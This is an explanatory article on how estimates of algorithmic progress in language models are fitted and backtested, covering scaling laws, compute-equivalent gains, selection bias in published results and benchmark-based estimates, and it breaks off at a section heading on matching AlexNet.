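# Backtesting models of algorithmic progress in machine learning against historical results

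## What it means to backtest a model of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI systems, as opposed to growth in the hardware and money they put into training. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance. A model of algorithmic progress, or progress model, is a formula for how fast that reduction grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted one to published results and found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. They extrapolated this to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but note that they did not observe a gain of that size anywhere in their data.

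Backtesting helps show whether to believe an estimate of algorithmic progress. The analyst takes the model as it stood at some date, works out what it implies about a past case, and compares that with the actual result. Often nobody ran the relevant experiment at the time, so someone has to run it now with the old methods.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. For language models, a standard approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes estimates of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP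 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

Most of this work measures performance by loss, the average error of a language model's predictions on text outside its training data. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3. Lower loss is better, but text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss.

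A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, or from parameters and data. Ho and colleagues built on the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 along with a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the errors from having a finite network and a finite amount of text. With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the billion-parameter network above has a predicted loss of 2.58. Making the network and its text each ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the predicted loss to 2.13. Returns diminish, but regularly enough that researchers can convert an improvement in loss into an amount of compute.

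The recipe of a training run is its architecture, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), its schedule and its settings. The data are separate from the recipe, though some estimates combine the two. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better training text from that of using text more effectively, so the gain they estimated includes both.

The two architectures that matter most for the historical comparison are the recurrent network and the Transformer. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading recurrent design before 2017, adds gates that control what the summary keeps. In a Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, each position in the text draws directly on earlier positions instead of a running summary, and training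 can process all positions at once.

### The gain as a function of compute

If a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, so it can vary with scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f(C), where f is the gain. A single figure such as "tenfold" is the value of f at one value of C, and it describes the whole comparison only if f is constant.

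Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. It is the amount of compute the older reference algorithm would have needed to achieve the same result.

For a hypothetical pair of methods, f is 10 when the old method uses 10^18 FLOP. As the old method's compute increases, f could stay at 10 or rise smoothly, reaching 100 at 10^22 FLOP.

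| Compute the old method needs | Compute the new method needs, if f stays at 10 | Compute the new method needs, if f grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^17 | 10^17 |
| 10^20 | 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 10^20 |

Suppose a team adopted the new method long ago and has invented nothing since, but has increased its training compute a thousandfold, from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP. An observer measures the team's results by how much compute the old method would need to match them. If f grows, that amount rises from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute. The observer divides this by the thousandfold increase in physical compute and attributes the remaining factor of ten to algorithmic progress. If f is constant, the same calculation leaves a factor of one, which is correct because the team only scaled up.

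Much of the literature estimates progress from this kind of leftover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to measured inputs and so attribute to technology. The conventional assumption is that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so any gain that T doesn't explain is attributed to A. The paper argues that this assumption is wrong, citing results from Gundlach and colleagues. It also sketches an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, no matter what algorithms researchers invented.

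To see why f can grow with compute, suppose that, above the irreducible part, the old method's loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−b). Setting the two losses equal makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If the exponents are equal, f is constant and the two loss curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If b is larger, the new method's line is steeper and the gap widens as compute grows. In the invented example, a/b is three quarters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls improvements "scale-dependent" if they lower loss by more, relative to earlier methods, at larger compute. Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference in slope when they trained LSTMs and Transformers side by side.

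The estimated gain depends heavily on the choice of reference algorithm. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the gain from a series of increasingly large Transformers of one fixed modern design grows about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

It is hard to tell the two versions apart from historical trends alone. In the invented example, the gain rises tenfold for every thousandfold rise in the team's own compute, so if budgets grow at a steady exponential rate, the gain grows at a third of that rate, even with no new ideas. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which treats progress as a constant multiplier on compute, says that allowing for changing exponents would not change its results, because it would only rescale a growth rate already in the framework. That seems right for steady growth. But if the growth rate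 of compute halved, the growing-f account predicts that the rate of measured algorithmic progress would also halve, while an account in which progress depends only on time predicts no change.

### Two directions of comparison

One can ask how much compute a new method needs to match an old method's performance, or how much the old method would have needed to match the new method's. The informal essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* observes that people often conflate these questions, that the answers may differ, and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

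The gain at old performance and the gain at new performance are equal if f is constant, but they differ if f grows, even at a single budget. If both invented methods are given 10^18 FLOP, the new method can reproduce the old result with 10^17, so the gain at old performance is 10. The old method would need about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP to reproduce the new result, so the gain at new performance is about 22. At a budget of 10^22 FLOP, the two gains are 100 and roughly 460.

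Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the gain at an old level of performance by training newer image classifiers until they matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the gain at the new level of performance. Their procedure is to train two systems with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without, and then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match the improved system. The gain is C′/C.

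Forecasters need the gain measured at the new level of performance. They typically take the relation between compute and capability that held for past methods and extend it to a higher level of effective compute. This makes sense only if effective compute measures how much compute the past methods would have required. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines it that way, as the increase in raw computation that would reach the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. To estimate the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it compounds a threefold annual gain in training efficiency over four years, which gives a multiplier of about 80. This step is sound if f is constant. If f grows, the threefold rate holds only for the range of compute and the direction of comparison used to measure it.

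Hernandez and Brown took a similar step when they estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain in reaching AlexNet's level of performance. They had in mind "scaling up" the models of 2012 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. The first system to reach a new capability may already need much less compute than its predecessors would have, but nobody measures that saving because nobody scales the predecessors that far. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute.

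This is why the historical record rarely contains the number forecasters want. While a method was current, large budgets did not exist, and once they did, developers had no reason to spend them on an obsolete architecture. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the more recent example of a GPT-4 ten times larger, whose performance with the techniques of its day cannot be determined from published data. Hernandez and Brown first wanted to know what an elite team of 2012 could have achieved with a vast amount of compute, but dropped the question because the answer could not be observed. The closest substitute they could think of was to have able physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern methods work on the same problems, which would have been very expensive. In some cases, the old method's loss may level off above the loss the new method reaches, so that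 no budget closes the gap and f is undefined there.

### From goodness of fit to counterfactual retraining

The weakest check on a progress model is its fit to the data used to build it, because a formula with enough free parameters will follow almost any set of points. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites several studies which found that the error margins forecasters derive from such a fit also tend to be too narrow.

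Cross-validation is a stricter test, in which the analyst fits the formula to part of the data and predicts the rest. Ho and colleagues used it to compare about 90 versions of their progress model, leaving out one observation at a time, and the version they preferred explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Cross-validation guards against overfitting, but it is a poor test of how well the formula predicts future results, because when the analyst leaves out a language model from 2018, the data still include models from 2017 and 2019. It also did little to determine the form of f, since versions with other kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, typically explained between 88% and 91%.

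A temporal hold-out tests how well a model forecasts by fitting it to data up to a date and scoring it only on later data. Farmer and Lafond, who call this hindcasting, applied it to the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They fitted a simple exponential trend to five yearly changes at a time and made every forecast that later data could check, for a total of 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. Their model also predicts the size of its forecast errors. With m yearly changes in the fit and a forecast τ years ahead, the predicted mean squared error, in units of the technology's yearly variance, is (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m). For m = 5, the typical error at ten years is five times the error at one year, so a large error at a long horizon need not count against the model.

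In AI, researchers have run hold-outs mostly on benchmark scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a trend in a combined capability score to data up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated scores over the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard, and they attribute the underestimate to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) sorted AI models into four successive groups, fitted its forecasts to the earlier groups and tested them on the next. Release date was a better predictor than training compute. This helps with forecasting but not with attributing progress to particular causes, because release date combines the effects of compute, data and methods.

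The same weakness affects any temporal hold-out. It can test a progress model only on the combinations of method and compute that researchers actually used, and newer methods and larger compute budgets mostly arrived together. A model can therefore predict total progress correctly for years while misjudging how much came from each.

Counterfactual retraining avoids this problem by training the old method now, under conditions it never had, and measuring what it achieves. Ho and colleagues describe a precedent from outside machine learning. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware, and 2019 solvers on hardware from about 1999. Both pairings solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that algorithms and hardware had mattered about equally. For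 language models, the conditions to vary are compute, tuning and training text. Patel and Han varied the text in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. An ablation, which removes or reverts one component of a modern method and measures the loss in performance, is easier to run but answers a narrower question, since everything else stays modern.

### What a full backtest requires

Retraining an old network tests a progress model only if the analyst has first frozen that model at a date, with every constant fixed before anyone knows the result. If its makers adjust the formula after the experiment, it is once again a fit to known results.

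The frozen model must then yield a definite prediction that specifies the old method, the budget and the text, which "efficiency triples every year" does not. In the invented example, a progress model that assumes a constant f and takes its value from runs at 10^18 FLOP predicts that the old method at 10^22 FLOP will match the new method at 10^21. This prediction is conditional on compute, an approach with good precedent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested formulas that link a product's cost to its cumulative production, and supplied the true production figures in advance so that errors in forecasting production would not affect the comparison.

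Treating the old method fairly is the hardest condition to meet. Careless tuning makes the old method look worse than it was and inflates the measured gain, while tuning with too much modern knowledge makes it look better and shrinks the gain. Gundlach and colleagues faced this problem when deciding whether to use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that a strong 2017 study recommended and 5.9 without dropout, and they left dropout out. That is surely the fairer choice when web text is abundant, and a researcher in 2017 with the same text might well have made it, but nobody can prove that. They also concede that a long search for the best LSTM settings at every size might narrow the gap they measured, since the corresponding search for Transformers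 took the field years.

The last component of a backtest is a scoring rule, also fixed in advance. Gains multiply, so the natural measure of error is a ratio. If the model predicts 10^21 FLOP and the experiment gives 10^20, the model is off by a factor of ten, as it would be if the two numbers were swapped. The rule should reward narrow intervals as well as coverage, because a progress model with wide enough intervals is nearly impossible to refute. For example, Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a 5-month halving time compounds to a total gain of roughly three million times, and a 14-month halving time to roughly 200 times.

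## Statistical models fitted to published results

Later experiments have mostly tested the progress model that Ho and colleagues published in 2024, which is a scaling law with the calendar year added. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted an earlier model of the same kind to image classifiers and attributed about 45% of their improvement to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Fitting such a model requires no new training runs, only a large collection of published results. But the results must vary enough in date and scale for a statistical fit to separate their effects, and the main dispute about these models is whether they do.

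### Adding the calendar year to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues gathered results for about 400 language models from more than 200 papers, including 25 models they evaluated themselves. Each result was a perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on one of three standard test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. They also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 had all of these. For the main fit they kept at most three models from any one paper.

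They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more productive by a constant percentage every year. After t years, a network with N parameters performs like an older one with N × e^(at) parameters, and D tokens do the work of D × e^(bt). Substituting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

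with a = α_year/α and b = β_year/β. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss E because their data could not pin it down. They let A and B differ between the test texts and used the same four exponents for all of them.

The fitted values were α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. So a is about 0.06 and b is 0.9, which means that a parameter became about 6% more productive each year and a token about 2.5 times as productive. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and effective compute grew by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year. It doubled every ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, a little under nine months, which means that the compute needed for a given loss halved in that time. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and obtained a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

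In this formula, the compute-equivalent gain f is constant across scales, so a method that is t years newer reduces the parameters and tokens needed by the same two factors in a run of any size. The model therefore predicts that any old method will match a new one if its compute is increased by a factor that depends only on the years between them.

The 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023 comes from compounding this rate. At 8.4 months per halving, nine years give a factor of about 7,400 and ten years about 20,000, so the published figure seems to count both end years. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which puts the growth in effective compute at 22 billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for somewhat under two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues point out that early researchers were unlikely to have trained on huge budgets, so a gap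 of 22,000 was unlikely to appear in the data even if it existed. They also warn of two effects that their formula does not capture: some innovations may help only at large scale, and older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scale.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" used Shapley values to divide the improvement in loss between causes. This method from game theory averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger networks and more data accounted for roughly 60–95% of the improvement between pairs of well-known models, and better algorithms for roughly 5–40%. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only about 5% from an early Transformer from 2018 to GPT-2 a year later.

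Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of the Transformer by adding one constant to their model that multiplies the loss of every Transformer in the data. Using 103 Transformers and 127 other models, they estimated that the Transformer reduces loss by 4.6%, with an interval from 3.0% to 7.0%. This reduction is equivalent to roughly a sevenfold increase in compute because the fitted loss falls slowly with scale. In this version of the model, seven times the compute, split evenly between a larger network and more text, lowers the two error terms by about 7.5% and 2.8%. At a budget of 10^25 FLOP, their median estimate of the equivalent increase in compute was 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

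At 10^22 FLOP the estimate was 6.6, almost the same, because the model applies a single constant to Transformers of every size. Gundlach and colleagues allowed the gain to grow with compute. They extrapolated from their own training runs and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

### What cross-validation could settle

Ho and colleagues fitted each of 15 candidate formulas with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls weakly supported constants towards zero. They compared the resulting 90 versions by leave-one-out cross-validation. They also ran a few formulas with no algorithmic progress as a baseline. The table gives the best score across the six strengths for some of these formulas.

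| Formula | Mean squared error on held-out models |
|---|---|
| Steady progress in parameters and data (the preferred formula) | 0.0486 |
| Steady progress in data only | 0.0487 |
| Steady progress in parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Steady progress, plus exponents that change over time | 0.0486 |
| Steady progress, with separate exponents for Transformers | 0.0501 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 |
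| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |

Most of the preferred formula's R² of 0.91 comes from network size and training data. The formula with no algorithmic progress has a mean squared error of 0.0631 and still explains about 88% of the variation in held-out losses. The typical error in loss is 0.22 with progress and 0.25 without it. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, or loss by about 0.1, so even the preferred formula's typical error is equivalent to about two years of progress.

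Leaving out the date raises the squared error by 30%, which is reasonable evidence that methods improved but much weaker evidence about how. A formula in which all the progress comes from better use of data predicts about as well as one in which it all comes from better use of parameters. The 95% intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero, and in the resampled fits a high value of one goes with a low value of the other, so only their combined effect is fairly well determined.

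When changing exponents were the only source of progress, the formula predicted no better than one with no progress at all, and Ho and colleagues concluded that this kind of progress was negligible. But the test may have been weak. They made the exponents depend on the logarithm of the year, and if the year enters as a number such as 2018, its logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. The exponents could then barely change unless the logarithm's fitted coefficient was very large. The formula that combines steady progress with changing exponents scored as well as the preferred one. Giving Transformers their own exponents reduced accuracy only slightly, and that version is closest to the growing-f account because the gain from a steeper curve increases with compute.

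The predictions of these formulas differ most for old methods used with large amounts of compute, and the data contain hardly any such cases. When Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from models other than Transformers, the median halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse.

They also tested whether the rate of progress had changed, by allowing a single break at the start of a chosen year. With the break at 2017, progress was much faster afterwards. For the other years they tried between 2016 and 2020, the difference was usually marginal. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they describe the test as statistically underpowered, and data from before 2017 are sparse.

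Most other modelling choices mattered less to the central estimate. The halving time was 8.8 months with an irreducible loss added, 8.0 months after allowing for different vocabularies, and 8.1 months after allowing for correlation between models from the same paper. The definition of training data mattered more. Ho and colleagues normally used the size of the dataset. When they instead counted every token the network processed, including repeats, and dropped the models for which this was unknown, the median fell to 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9. Pooling the ten formulas that did best in cross-validation gave 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The pooled interval is the better guide to the uncertainty because it accounts for some of the doubt about which formula is right.

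Comparing these variants cannot reveal an error that they all share. For example, later models could often use more preceding text when predicting each token, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this lowered loss by 10–60% as much as the algorithmic progress they measured. Better training text can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. In a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training set while keeping its size fixed cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. If algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by 10% a year, this change is equivalent to between three and four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect the effect to matter for only a small number of their models, including GPT-2.

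None of these checks is a temporal hold-out, which would fit the formula to models published before, say, 2019 and then predict the losses of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher from their known sizes, training data and dates. The dataset contains what such a test needs, but Ho and colleagues report only the leave-one-out version. In that version, the fit that predicts a left-out model often includes other models from the same paper, and Ho and colleagues found that errors for models from the same paper are correlated at about 0.45. The hold-out of combined benchmark scores described earlier tested a trend in capability, and its result would have been the same whatever share of that trend was due to algorithms.

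### Labs choose their compute after seeing their algorithms

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a problem that a larger dataset would not remove. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, but some labs are ahead of others. A lab can also choose the size of a training run after small experiments have shown how good its methods are. The dataset does not record this difference in quality, so the fit attributes its effects to other factors.

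To keep the algebra short, Whitfill considers only the data term. The network is so large that its size no longer matters, and the irreducible loss is zero. In logarithms, the true relation is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

where ε measures how far a lab's algorithms are ahead of the trend for that year. The analyst cannot see ε and fits the same equation without the last term. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to the amount of data. But suppose that labs with better algorithms use less data. Their models then do well despite small training sets, extra data seems to help very little, and the fitted β is too small. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so dividing by too small a β makes progress look too fast. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the bias runs the other way and progress looks too slow.

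Let p be the true rate of progress and g the rate at which training sets grew, both as continuous annual rates. Let r be the covariance of ln D and ε, divided by the variance of ln D around its own time trend. Whitfill's large-sample result can then be written in two lines:

fitted β = β × (1 + r)

fitted rate of progress + g = (p + g)/(1 + r)

Multiplying the two lines together cancels (1 + r), so the fit gets the total yearly improvement right regardless of the selection. Its only error is in how it divides that improvement between more data and better algorithms. A temporal hold-out might not expose this error if labs kept choosing their budgets in the same way.

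Whitfill thinks r could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with a strong engineering team may have both better algorithms and more data, which would make r positive. r would instead be negative if a company with leading algorithms saw no reason to pay for a huge dataset, while a rival with worse algorithms had to compensate with scale.

Whitfill compares two estimates of β as suggestive evidence for a negative r. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit to published results gives about 0.04. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 in the ratio β_year/β makes the rate of progress about nine times smaller. A halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years, and the total gain over nine years would be less than threefold. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

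Whitfill also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. The true rate of progress was set at 45% a year, and only the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality varied, with 1,000 simulations for each value. The standard fit gave an average rate of 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much labs are assumed to differ within a year, which Whitfill had no measurement of, so the simulations mainly show that a moderate correlation could bias the estimate substantially.

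The ninefold figure is hard to support under Whitfill's algebra, because it corrects β but not β_year, and selection biases both. If selection explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, then 1 + r would be about 0.11. With a fitted rate of 0.9, the true rate of progress would then be negative unless training sets had grown by less than about 12% a year. They grew far faster, so in this simplified setting selection could explain the whole gap only if algorithms were getting worse.

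Much of the gap may arise because Ho and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss, so its exponents have to describe the whole loss, while the experimental exponent describes only the part above the irreducible loss. With the Chinchilla constants given earlier, training the billion-parameter network on ten times as much text lowers the predicted loss from 2.58 to 2.33. Fitting a power law in data alone to that change, with no irreducible loss, would give an exponent of about 0.045, even though the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula is 0.28. An exponent that is low for this reason need not distort the estimated rate of progress, because β_year would shrink in the same proportion.

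Ho and colleagues considered this explanation but gave it little weight, because their exponents hardly changed when they added an irreducible loss to the formula. However, the fitted irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was zero, so this was a weak test. They prefer to explain the result by the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In that range, the Chinchilla scaling law has a similar slope to an earlier law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose exponent for compute is only about 0.05, so the two laws are hard to distinguish using these data.

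None of this answers Whitfill's general objection, since nobody has measured r for these models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review by a co-author of the 2024 model, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill suggests either finding an outside influence that changed labs' compute without changing their algorithms, or assigning compute experimentally. Counterfactual retraining takes the second approach. The experimenter sets the compute budget for retraining an old method, so the method's quality cannot influence the budget.

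### Estimates from benchmark scores

The 2024 dataset covers only next-token prediction, and only up to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues use benchmarks of question answering, mathematics, coding and other tasks. Single benchmarks are of little use for long-run trends because they soon become too easy, so the paper combines 38 of them into one scale. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the slope times capability minus difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models.

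The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, assuming that the models in a family share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. This answers part of Whitfill's objection, because differences in quality between labs cannot affect a comparison within one family. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

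The price of this approach is that k depends on 12 language models, four in each family. Because k sits in the denominator of an exponent, modest differences between families become large differences in the result. Ho and colleagues also tried estimating k from all models at once, and fitting compute and release date together:

| How the effect of compute was estimated | Annual fall in required compute (95% interval) |
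|---|---|
| Within the LLaMA family | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Within the LLaMA 2 family | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Within the LLaMA 3.1 family | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| Across all models, ignoring release dates | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Across all models, fitting compute and release date together | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

The two estimates across all models depend heavily on how the effects of compute and time are separated. Larger models also tended to have better algorithms, so an analyst who ignores dates attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute and finds slow progress. Including the date adds a variable closely correlated with compute, so small features of the data determine how much of the effect is attributed to each. Ho and colleagues trust the within-family estimates more, though they could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed so much from its predecessors. They give an overall range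 from no progress to 50-fold a year.

They also assumed that k does not change as algorithms improve. If it does, the gain depends on scale, and the sixfold rate applies only to the range of compute in the data. They had too few leading models at very different compute scales to check this.

### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

A simpler method, which does not use k, is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. Ho and colleagues tried this for their 2024 paper but decided against it, partly because the result varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the level chosen. They tried it again for the benchmark paper, where it gave annual reductions in compute from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

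Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, made the method its main analysis. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score thresholds, Scher fitted a line to the models that successively set a new low for the training compute used to reach it. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. A mean of the logarithmic slopes, with weights that Scher assigned by judgement, gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

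Few models determine each line, and most of the lines are short:

| Index score to reach | Models that set the line | Period | Annual fall in required compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5-fold |
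| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

Some of these numbers plainly do not measure algorithmic progress. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less estimated compute, and as Scher points out, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that difference monthly would wrongly imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

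The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. Because it always picks the model with the lowest compute so far, a model whose compute is underestimated sets a new record, while one whose compute is overestimated is usually not selected. A few such underestimates in the Epoch AI database led early versions of Scher's analysis to give rates of around 200-fold. The first model on a line is an exception, since overestimating its compute makes the line steeper. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the data lack compute figures or index scores for weaker predecessors. It probably used far more compute than a score of 5 or 10 required, and the four lines are not independent because they share this starting point.

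Scher tested the influence of single models by removing each record-holder in turn and recalculating the line. For a score of 10, the slope then ranged from almost no progress to a factor of ten million a year. Lines with more models usually changed less, and Scher concluded that outliers were not the main cause of the high rates. A commenter on the essay suspected that Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1 model were responsible because their developers had used compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The median is the safer figure because a line with a slope of 30,000 hardly affects it.

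Scher's rate is also narrower in scope than the 2024 model's. It measures what Scher calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. Later developers can train on the outputs of the earlier, larger model (distillation), and the estimate of their compute leaves out the compute used for that larger model. The estimates also generally omit post-training, which follows the main training run, and the computation a reasoning model uses while answering, although both raise scores. Newer models may also have been trained specifically for the tasks in the index. All of this makes the catch-up rate higher than the rate at which algorithms alone improve. The 2024 model covered only the main training run, so Scher's 16-fold rate does not contradict its factor of about 2.7 a year.

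Scher's overall estimate was about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Scher used this efficiency rate to make a forecast, so later data can test it, as in a temporal hold-out. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter, who took Scher's data at face value, predicted 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

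Scher's forecast is specific and has a date, but its interval is too wide to distinguish between the competing rates. If the requirement halved every 8.4 months, as the 2024 model estimates, it would fall to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is inside Scher's interval, so the forecast would have counted as correct even if progress had exactly matched the slower rate. It is just outside the commenter's interval, which makes the commenter's forecast more informative. Scoring either forecast also requires a fixed version of the index, and Scher expected the index's makeup to change.

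Epoch AI's review found that published estimates of algorithmic progress, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. All of the estimates are based on observational data. The review's best guess, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

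## Training newer models to an old performance target

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem in published results by training the models themselves. The cheapest such experiment measures how much compute newer methods need to match an old model's performance. Hernandez and Brown ran the first experiment of this kind on neural networks in 2020.

### Matching AlexNet

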